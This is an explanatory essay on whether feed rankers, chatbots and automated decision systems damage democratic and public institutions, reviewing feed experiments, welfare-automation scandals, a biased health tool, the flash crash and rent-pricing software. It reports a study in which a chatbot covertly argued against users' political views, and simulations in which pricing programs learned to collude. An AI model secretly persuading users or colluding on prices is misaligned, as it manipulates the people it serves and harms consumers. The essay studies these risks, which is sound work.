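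For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, including tolerance and hedonism, and compared their answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to reflect their values. But X's ranker was more likely to select posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, as Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* explains.

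Replies seem to be the main reason for the mismatch between people's feeds and their values. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but often replied to posts that didn't. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions but seemed to influence the ranker far more than that share would suggest. The mismatch was greater for Democrats. Epstein told the site that X might carry more right-wing posts, or that Democrats might argue more often with posts they dislike. The researchers observed feeds without changing them, so they could not prove that replies caused the mismatch.

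X appears to have reached a similar diagnosis. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said in response to the study that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into angry replies. X had since given more weight to predicted replies when the post came from a friend, and Bier said this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the published code, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other. If Ana and post A's author followed each other, A's score would rise to 0.42 and A would correctly rank above B, even though the proxy would be the same.

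An engagement ranking contains very little information about how well posts match people's values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let X users set controls for the values they wanted to see, then reordered their feeds accordingly. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the match between the new order and X's averaged 0.06 across 188 feeds.

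Survey answers, like clicks, are an imperfect proxy for what people value. Someone may ask for more serious news because that seems the respectable answer, then scroll past it. The case that feeds are misaligned with users' values is strongest where several measures give the same result, as they do for hostile political posts, which users rate poorly and which leave them feeling worse.

### What happened when researchers changed the feeds

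The largest early tests of whether ranked feeds change users' politics took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, switched some users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the change did not significantly affect their views on issues, political knowledge or affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

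Another experiment in the same project, involving 23,377 Facebook users, reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes, including extremism and belief in false claims.

Meta, which owns both platforms, helped run these experiments. But according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by New York University's CSMaP research centre, Meta could not censor the findings, and the lead academics had the final say over what they wrote.

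The results are good evidence that changing an established user's feed for a few months does little to their politics, but weaker evidence that ranking is harmless. The chronological feed showed people on Facebook fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones, and these changes could have cancelled each other out. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed during the study, so Guess and colleagues were not comparing the chronological feed with the ranked feed that people normally used.

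A more direct test is to change only people's exposure to hostile posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people who had installed a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties, and the extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four. After three days with their normal feeds, some people spent a week with hostile posts moved far down, and others with extra hostile posts added.

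People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that feelings in the US normally take about three years to change this much. The figures are imprecise, though, and the true warming could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 4 degrees. People also reported more anger and sadness while reading feeds with extra hostile posts, but the survey afterwards showed no clear difference in either emotion.

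Hostile posts can therefore affect how people feel about their opponents. It is less clear how much a ranker adds to the hostility. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that is typical, an engagement ranker would spread hostility mostly by showing people more politics of every kind. Milli and colleagues' results suggest a worse effect, because Twitter's ranker chose more hostile posts even among political ones. The two studies defined hostility differently and took place over a year apart, and the ranker may have changed in between.

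*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer test across Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. Taken together, the five alternatives narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. They reduced a broader index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from 50th to 49th place in a line of 100 people ordered from least to most polarised.

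That is a tiny change for one person, but Stray and colleagues argue that it matters because a platform could apply it to everyone at once, indefinitely. They could change only what people saw on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a change by the platform itself might have a larger effect. People also trusted others slightly more. But there was no significant effect on political knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

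The alternative feeds only slightly changed how much time people spent on the platforms. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. These figures suggest that, at least on X, a less hostile feed need not reduce the time people spend there, though competition for attention may discourage companies from giving up engagement ranking.

### Why turning a ranker off may not undo its effects

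Most people in the Meta experiments had already been using ranked feeds for years. If a ranker changes people's views mainly in their first few months of use, taking it away later would have little effect, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the ranker never had any effect.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of both switching the ranked feed on and switching it off. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the participants were already using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. This let them compare people who had just started using the ranked feed with similar people who hadn't, and people who had just stopped using it with similar people who continued.

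Turning the ranker on made people's political attitudes more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, on an index that combined policy priorities with views on current events. This is roughly equivalent to moving someone from 50th to 55th place in a line of 100 people ordered from least to most conservative. For example, 25 per cent of people who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed with the chronological feed. People who switched were also less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Turning the ranker off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

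The accounts people follow may explain the difference. X's ranked feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological feed, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. Some new users of the ranked feed began following conservative activists they came across there. A chronological feed shows the latest posts from the accounts a person follows, so those activists would still appear after the person turned the ranker off.

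The researchers checked this by looking at what each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the experiment. Conservative accounts supplied 60 per cent more of the posts for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had stayed off it. Long-term users of the ranked feed had probably made similar choices years earlier. When they turned the ranker off, they kept the list of accounts it had helped them build.

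This would also fit a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook altogether became less polarised, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranker. It makes the Meta results less reassuring, since a chronological feed full of accounts that a ranker once recommended is a poor approximation of a feed that was never ranked.

The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average, and the difference between turning the ranker on and off remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for this. But these people might also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as wanting more control over what they read. There were only about 1,200 of them, and the shift in attitudes was mainly among Republicans and independents. The study also covers only one platform in one summer, so it can't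 show that Meta's rankers had similar effects.

It is also unclear whether X's conservative tilt was misalignment. If Elon Musk, the company's owner, wanted the tilt, the ranker was doing what he intended. A researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that Musk wouldn't have needed to order it, because right-wing and populist posts attract more reactions and the model has learned to promote posts that do. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a right-wing tilt in the ranker Twitter introduced in 2016, long before Musk bought the company. That makes it more believable that the tilt was unintended in the early years, but it doesn't rule out a deliberate choice later.

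In experiments on commercial platforms, researchers also don't know exactly how the ranker works, and the company can change it halfway through. A team led by William Brady avoided these problems by building its own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders supply ranking systems. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how 2,000 American users spent the eight weeks around the 2024 election with an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or a feed that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

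The engagement-ranked feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile towards the other party and underestimated how much others disapproved of toxic posts, but they did not post, like or share differently. Bluesky's users lean left, so conservative activists are unlikely to explain the increase in outrage, and nobody at the company had chosen the ranker's target. The experiment is therefore the cleanest evidence that optimising for engagement can by itself increase the outrage in a feed.

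It also suggests how a feed could harm politics without changing anyone's opinion on an issue. If people wrongly believe that others accept abuse, they may be less willing to object to it. The experiment was too short to show whether this happens, and two months of a distorted feed barely changed people's own behaviour.

### Chatbots are stronger persuaders, in some settings

A feed can only choose among posts that people have written, while a general system such as a chatbot can write its own arguments and answer a person's objections. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

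These results come from systems set up to persuade people, whereas an engagement ranker is not set up to promote any particular opinion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) offers a closer comparison. In this experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

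The gap suggests that much of a chatbot's persuasive power comes from holding someone's attention on one question. Someone who asks for a recipe and gets a passing remark about taxes has little reason to think about taxes. Feeds may have a similar limitation, because most posts aren't about politics and people scroll past them quickly. But unlike the covert chatbot, feeds can introduce people to accounts that they go on to follow for years, and those accounts are free to persuade openly.

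These systems can't be reliably ranked by the size of the numbers, because the studies measured different things. The 21 points refer to opinion on one economic policy, the 0.12 standard deviations to an index of many attitudes, and Piccardi and colleagues' 2 degrees to feelings about a party. People may change their minds much more easily about a policy they have rarely considered than about which party they support. Donations, unlike these three figures, measure behaviour. The studies also differ in how long the treatment lasted, and an effect measured soon after a conversation may fade.

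A system's effect on politics also depends on how many people it reaches. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot moves opinion by 21 points among the 1 per cent of voters who agree to discuss a policy with it. The average shift across all voters is then only about 0.2 points. A feed that moved half the electorate by 1 point would shift the average by 0.5 points, more than twice as much. A narrow system with a weak effect on each person can therefore matter more than a much more persuasive general one.

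### From changed attitudes to damaged institutions

None of these experiments measured lasting damage to institutions, and more conservative views on immigration or Ukraine are not such damage. Voters in a working democracy often change their minds, and institutions exist partly to turn those changes into policy. A better reason for concern is that X's ranker showed people fewer posts from news organisations and more from activists, which could leave voters less able to agree on basic facts, though Gauthier and colleagues did not test for this effect.

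Greater hostility between parties doesn't necessarily weaken a democracy either. Stray and colleagues cite research linking affective polarisation to weaker support for democratic rules, but acknowledge that other scholars find little evidence of this. In their own experiment, people became slightly less polarised, but their support for political violence did not measurably fall. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) calls the idea that social media is a primary cause of polarisation a misperception. The long-term trend partly supports this view, since affective polarisation in the United States has been rising for about four decades and Twitter did not introduce its ranked feed until 2016. But feeds could still have made polarisation worse, and the trend alone can't show by how much.

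Experiments that assign feeds to individuals also can't detect effects that reach everyone. Suppose researchers give 5,000 voters a ranked feed and another 5,000 a chronological one. A senator notices that insults spread further than proposals on ranked feeds and starts insulting colleagues daily. Negotiations break down, and the government runs out of money. Both groups see the senator on television and receive their government payments late. The researchers find no difference between the groups, although ranked feeds helped cause the breakdown.

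Stray and colleagues recognise this limit. They cite evidence that content creators change what they produce to suit a ranker, and they expect that politicians and journalists would behave more constructively if widely used feeds rewarded it. If so, experiments on individual users understate feeds' effects. Such experiments could also miss benefits. If posts in a ranked feed help to expose a corrupt minister, people with chronological feeds also get a more honest government.

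To find out, researchers would need to compare whole electorates. A platform could, for instance, introduce a new ranker in some regions a year before others. Researchers could track whether local councils in those regions still passed budgets on time, whether losing candidates accepted the results and whether residents trusted election officials. This comparison would miss damage to national institutions, which the regions share. Politicians everywhere might also adapt as soon as the new ranker reached enough of their voters.

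## Have automated decisions damaged public services and markets?

The damage from automated decisions is easier to document than the political effects of social media feeds, because welfare agencies record whom they accuse and how much they reclaim. Governments have used faulty automation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who didn't owe it. Automated systems have also directed extra health care away from sicker patients, contributed to a crash in share prices that lasted a few minutes, and probably raised some rents. Only the health-care case is a clear example of misaligned AI. Harsh policy caused much of the harm in the welfare cases, and one of the welfare systems relied on simple arithmetic.

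### Why most people a fraud tool flags can be innocent

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1 per cent of the claims are fraudulent. The agency buys a tool that catches 90 per cent of fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

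The tool flags 5,850 people, of whom 900, or about 15 per cent, are guilty. Honest people outnumber fraudsters among the flagged because there were 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the tool would have to flag fewer than 1 in 100 honest claims.

Such a tool can still help an agency decide which claims to check, since a flagged claim is about 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. The harm depends on how the agency handles the flagged claims. If a caseworker reads the file and phones the claimant, most honest people lose an hour. But if the agency stops payments and demands money back, 4,950 honest households may be unable to pay their rent.

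The agency may not notice its mistake. Suppose it asks everyone flagged to prove their innocence, and half of the honest people miss the letter or can't find the documents. If the agency counts them as fraudsters, it will record 3,375 frauds among 5,850 flags, an apparent success rate of 58 per cent. A new version of the tool trained on those records would learn to flag more people like those wrongly counted as fraudsters.

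### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2012, the Dutch tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form for childcare allowance incorrectly or paid too little of the childcare bill themselves. NL Times (2020), covering the first parliamentary inquiry, reported that officials also regarded dual nationality as suspicious. Parents lost their allowance and had to repay what they had already received. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people wrongly treated as deliberate fraudsters.

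A risk classification model scored applications, and civil servants made extra checks on those with high scores. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the authority was up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for some kind of action, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes officials refusing to say which information they considered false or which documents were missing.

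DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000 and whose two daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families. Some of these families had already been in contact with child protection services, so the accusations may not have caused every removal.

The Dutch child benefits scandal became public in 2018. In October 2019 the highest administrative court abandoned its strict reading of the law, under which a small unpaid contribution could cost a family its whole allowance. DutchNews' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the government resigned in January 2021, after promising each family at least €30,000. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the finance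 ministry paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from officials. These payments total at least €600 million.

The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry into how the scandal happened, blames every branch of government. Parliament passed laws that erased the difference between fraud and a mistake, and judges who knew how badly families were suffering failed to protect them. Risk scoring was one cause among many. The inquiry also found that reclaimed benefits gave agencies an incentive to look for fraud where there was none. In this case people, rather than an automated system, were pursuing recovered money, which is a poor proxy for fraud prevented.

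The risk model explains much of the discrimination but less of the cruelty. Under a forgiving law, most of these parents would have received an annoying letter and perhaps a small bill, even with the same model. If families had instead been chosen for checks at random and the law had stayed the same, many would still have been ruined, though probably fewer of foreign descent.

### Averaged incomes in Australia and Michigan

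Australia's Robodebt scheme aimed to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. Software took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency invited the person to prove that their report was correct. Anyone who couldn't do so received a demand for repayment.

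Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$26,000, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. The software spreads her wages over the whole year, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income each fortnight she was on benefits. To disprove this, she may need old payslips, because the scheme covered years as far back as the 2010–11 tax year.

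Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings, who are the least likely to need benefits for part of a year. Peter Whiteford analysed averaging for the Royal Commission into robodebt. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he points out that it suits students especially badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

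Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The department paused it in January 2017 to make improvements. In April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was lawful, and the department resumed it. It ended in November 2019, shortly after the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process broke social security law.

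By then, according to the Australian Senate report *Accountability and justice*, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. It later cancelled the debts and refunded what people had paid. A class action added A$112 million in 2022. According to SBS, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share. That averages A$3,800 each, though individual payments may differ. Some claimants will wait until at least mid-2028 for an individual assessment, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

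Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in 2015 did not mention the averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while preparing the proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corruption. It referred no one for prosecution, because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

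Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar error with even less human involvement. Its computer system, MiDAS, began operating in October 2013 and could make fraud findings on its own. It looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, but sometimes created them by spreading a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If nobody answered within ten days, the system recorded fraud, and the claimant had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of up to four times that amount.

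The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants and a trade union sued. The state reviewed 22,427 of these findings and reversed 93 per cent. The invented fraud tool's flags are wrong less often, about 85 per cent of the time, and someone else makes the final decision. Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that victims could also sue for damages, and the state then agreed to pay $20 million.

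In a more recent British case, the tax authority suspended child benefit in 2025 for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had left the country for good. Many had come home, but the records did not show it. The records were wrong in much the same way as MiDAS's, but parents and journalists exposed the problem sooner, within months. After press reports that autumn, the authority apologised and promised to contact parents before stopping their payments.

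### A health tool that predicted the wrong thing

The first example of misalignment, hospital software that ranked patients by what their care had cost, has a real counterpart. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help with complicated illnesses. The industry applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

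The tool accurately predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race as an input. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The tool therefore gave them lower scores. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the hospital had chosen patients by their health instead, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

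Nobody had wanted to pass over sicker patients. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to change the prediction target to a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

The discovery also depended on the researchers' unusual access to the tool's scores, its target and the patients' medical records. A Dutch parent who received a demand for €30,000 knew that something had happened, but a patient whom the tool passed over usually didn't know it existed. That may explain why this case led to no compensation scheme like those for the welfare scandals. Inquiries and lawsuits probably miss many misaligned tools because the victims don't know they have grounds to complain.

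### Trades and rents

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. In a joint report, the two US market regulators traced the start of this "flash crash" to a fund that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The fund used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

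High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly began selling them to one another. This raised the trading volume without bringing in new long-term buyers. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

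Volume was a bad proxy for the market's ability to absorb sales. It usually rises when there are more buyers, but that afternoon it rose because computers were trading the same contracts back and forth. An automatic safeguard at the exchange contained this correlated failure by stopping trading in the contracts for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, some as low as a cent a share, and regulators introduced pauses for individual shares. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that had added to the pressure that day, so the crash also involved some misuse.

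If rent-setting software does damage, it does so slowly. RealPage, a Texas company, collects data from landlords, including unadvertised rents, and recommends a price for each flat. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued it, arguing that competing landlords who share private data and follow the same recommendations are no longer really competing. RealPage denied wrongdoing.

Estimates of the cost to tenants vary. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found evidence of coordination that added about $25 a month to the rent of affected flats. In December 2024, President Biden's economic advisers estimated $70. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords who use the software adjust to the market faster and cut rents more readily in a slump, so some of the price changes could reflect more efficient pricing rather than coordination.

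In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement with the US Department of Justice that would bar it from using other landlords' private data less than a year old and place it under an outside monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. By then, landlords and property managers, including the country's largest, had agreed to pay more than $140 million to settle tenants' claims.

The software gives landlords roughly the higher revenue they want, so the dispute is over whether they may lawfully pursue it together. More troublingly, programs could learn to collude without anyone instructing them to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and each was designed only to maximise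 its own profit, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it with temporary cuts of its own. The experiment shows that such collusion is possible but not how common it is, because the simulated market was much simpler than a real one and the programs needed very long training.

### Bad targets, bad data and bad policy

| Case | What the system calculated | Main cause of harm |
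|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | The risk that an application was wrong | Harsh policy, made worse by a discriminatory model |
| Robodebt | Average income per fortnight | An unlawful policy that officials kept in place despite warnings |
| MiDAS | Mismatches between records | Ordinary error, made worse by a policy of treating silence as guilt |
| US health-care tool | Future cost of care | Misaligned target |
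| Flash crash | How much to sell, given recent volume | Misaligned target, combined with other traders' reactions |
| RealPage | The most profitable rent | Software that did what its users wanted, at tenants' expense |

The earlier test for telling error from misalignment was whether a more capable system would do less damage. MiDAS's failure counts as an error by this test, because better matching of records would have cleared many of the people it accused. The health-care tool was misaligned, because predicting cost more accurately would not have reduced the damage.

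Robodebt fits neither description well. A more capable system could not have determined from the same annual figures which fortnights Mia worked. It might have reported this, but the agency had chosen to make claimants prove they didn't owe the money, and it kept doing so after it had good reason to doubt the method. Robodebt is strong evidence that automation lets a government apply a bad policy to hundreds of thousands of people at low cost, but weak evidence about misaligned AI.

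Most of these systems were also very simple. The Dutch model and the health-care tool learned from data, but Robodebt divided annual income by 26, and the fund's selling program followed a fixed rule. There are therefore fewer examples of misaligned narrow AI weakening institutions than the usual list of scandals suggests.

The list is also biased towards failure, because parliaments set up inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, not when a fraud tool saves money without hurting anyone. The cases prove that automated decisions can cause great harm, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

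### Does AI damage institutions by design?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, argue that AI will weaken the institutions that support democracy even when it is used exactly as its makers intend. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, which courts and hospitals put into practice. They describe three ways AI wears down these norms.

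AI undermines expertise because people who hand tasks to it lose the skills to do them, and new staff no longer learn from experienced colleagues. When the AI makes a mistake, somebody has to spend time finding and correcting it.

AI also bypasses deliberation. It moves rules that officials once had to state and defend into software, where the people they affect can't question them. Software also can't refuse an order on grounds of conscience, as a person can. Hartzog and Silbey give the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to report an apparent American missile attack, which turned out to be a false alarm.

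The last mechanism is isolation. People who turn to AI instead of colleagues have fewer chances to build trust or learn to handle disagreement. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which 42 per cent of workers who had received sloppy AI-written material from a colleague saw that colleague as less trustworthy afterwards.

The argument covers language models, predictive systems such as facial recognition, and automated decision systems such as content moderation, so it includes both narrow and general AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who admires the article, suggests in *How Generative AI is destroying society* that the argument applies mainly to generative AI. That is true of the point about isolation, since people don't use benefits-scoring tools for company. But the point about decisions applies at least as well to older tools, and is the one that can be tested against the welfare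 scandals.

These cases partly support Hartzog and Silbey's argument. Michigan's claimants had no caseworker to hear their side before the system found them guilty. Dutch parents couldn't get reasons for the decisions against them, but that was because human officials refused to give any. Hartzog and Silbey also overstate AI's role in a footnote that says it falsely accused 30,000 Dutch parents. The model helped to select people for checks, and the rest of the harm came from a harsh law and the officials who applied it. In Australia, officials left the rule out of the proposal to cabinet, even though it could be explained in a sentence.

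The Australian case fits the claim about expertise less well. Government lawyers still had the skill to spot the legal problem in 2014, before the scheme began, but people with more power chose not to act on their advice. Michigan is a better example, because the agency cut about a third of its staff around the time it introduced MiDAS, which left fewer people who could recognise a mistaken finding.

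Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that the article compares real AI with idealised institutions. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, he argues, has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Paul Horwitz, reviewing the article and Perlman's reply for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, adds that respect for institutions and their rules was declining long before AI arrived. He compares AI to an accelerant poured over a house already on fire. He also notes that Perlman's school is enthusiastic about AI and that Perlman drafted the reply with help from Claude, though neither fact discredits the objection.

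Hartzog and Silbey accept that institutions were already fragile, but argue that the safeguards that might make AI helpful tend to give way when managers are under pressure to save money or time. Robodebt supports this, since it continued for almost three years after an Ombudsman's investigation. Yet Hartzog and Silbey also call AI a "death sentence" for civic institutions, which implies that even careful use would destroy them. The scandals can't support that claim, because none of them involved careful use. The repair of the health-care tool counts against it, since the hospital's experts could have kept the software and changed what it predicted.

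### Has the damage lasted?

National surveys do not show people losing trust in these institutions or avoiding them, as we would expect if automated decisions had done lasting harm. In Australia, 51 per cent of people reported high or moderately high trust in public institutions in 2025, a record and up from 38 per cent in 2021, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust*. Trust rose while the Royal Commission was exposing the worst of Robodebt.

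The Dutch figures on trust are mixed. DutchNews' *Trust in Dutch politicians and parliament falls to record low* (2026) reports that only 25 per cent of adults trusted parliament in 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 2012. But 47 per cent trusted civil servants, more than in 2022, even though they had run the benefits system. The collapse of a cabinet in 2025 may explain parliament's low rating better than a scandal that broke seven years earlier.

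National surveys are poorly suited to measuring how automated decisions affect trust in government. Robodebt raised debts against about 2 per cent of Australian adults. Even if all of them had lost all trust in government, the national figure would have fallen by no more than about 2 percentage points unless other people were affected too. In the Netherlands, the 26,000 people wrongly treated as frauds are about 0.2 per cent of adults. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), which covers 33 member countries, finds that changes in trust in national government follow people's views of how it handles complex policy more closely than their everyday dealings with officials. A welfare agency could therefore lose its claimants' trust while the national average rose.

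Evidence from benefit users is more worrying but less reliable. *Ouders vrezen voor kinderopvangtoeslag* (2025), a December survey by the Dutch parents' group Stem van Ouders, found that 65 per cent of parents said childcare allowance caused them stress or fear, and 58 per cent named the scandal as an important reason. The group campaigns for a simpler system, and parents unhappy with the allowance may have been more likely to answer. Parents also have a current reason to worry, because about 135,000 of them a year still receive a demand for more than €1,000.

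Fear would do more damage if it stopped people from claiming benefits. CPB's *Onbenut recht*, a study by the Dutch government's economic forecasters, finds that the share of eligible people who don't claim healthcare allowance rose from almost 11 per cent to just over 12. That is a small change in a different benefit, and it could have many causes. A better test would compare parents whom the tax authority wrongly accused with similar parents it never investigated, to see how many in each group claimed the next benefit they were entitled to.

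Legal reform is another measure of recovery. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to challenge them, and a body with the power to audit them. Australia has since tightened the rules on what ministers must be told about a proposal's legality, which addresses the deception central to Robodebt. In 2024, the Dutch inquiry found that the laws and incentives behind the Dutch scandal were still in place and warned that it could happen again. Those weaknesses in Dutch law predate the risk model, and switching the model off did not remove them.

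## Do separate failures compound, or do societies repair them?

Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people, but government lawyers, a class action and a Royal Commission later helped to stop it, compensate its victims and expose the officials responsible. A society can survive many such failures if it repairs them as fast as they occur. For limited AI systems to help cause a collapse, their failures would have to compound, with each one adding to the damage from the others or making it harder to repair.

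There is good evidence that AI models share mistakes, but much less that AI failures spread from one institution to another. Nobody has measured whether AI weakens institutions faster than societies repair them.

### Four ways failures can compound

1. Correlated failure: many systems fail at once, and in the same way, because they share a model, data, supplier or design. If ten hospitals buy the same flawed admissions tool, a patient whom one hospital wrongly turns away will have no luck at the other nine.
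2. Tight coupling: one breakdown overloads the next system. When a hospital closes its emergency department, its patients go to the nearest one, which may then have to close too.
3. Feedback: a system's outputs shape its later inputs. A tool that learns from treatment records will find few records for the patients it turned away, and may learn that people like them need little treatment.
4. Damage to repair: a failure weakens the bodies that would correct it, such as courts, the press and regulators. If the health regulator has replaced most of its inspectors with software that shares the hospitals' flaw, complaints may go nowhere.

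Correlation, coupling and feedback make a failure larger or faster. When a society's means of repair are damaged, it is less able to recover from any failure, including those unrelated to AI.

### Different AI models often make the same mistakes

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that using AI from several companies protects against correlated failure less than one might hope, at least with language models.

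*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. When both were wrong, models from the same company were more likely to agree, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

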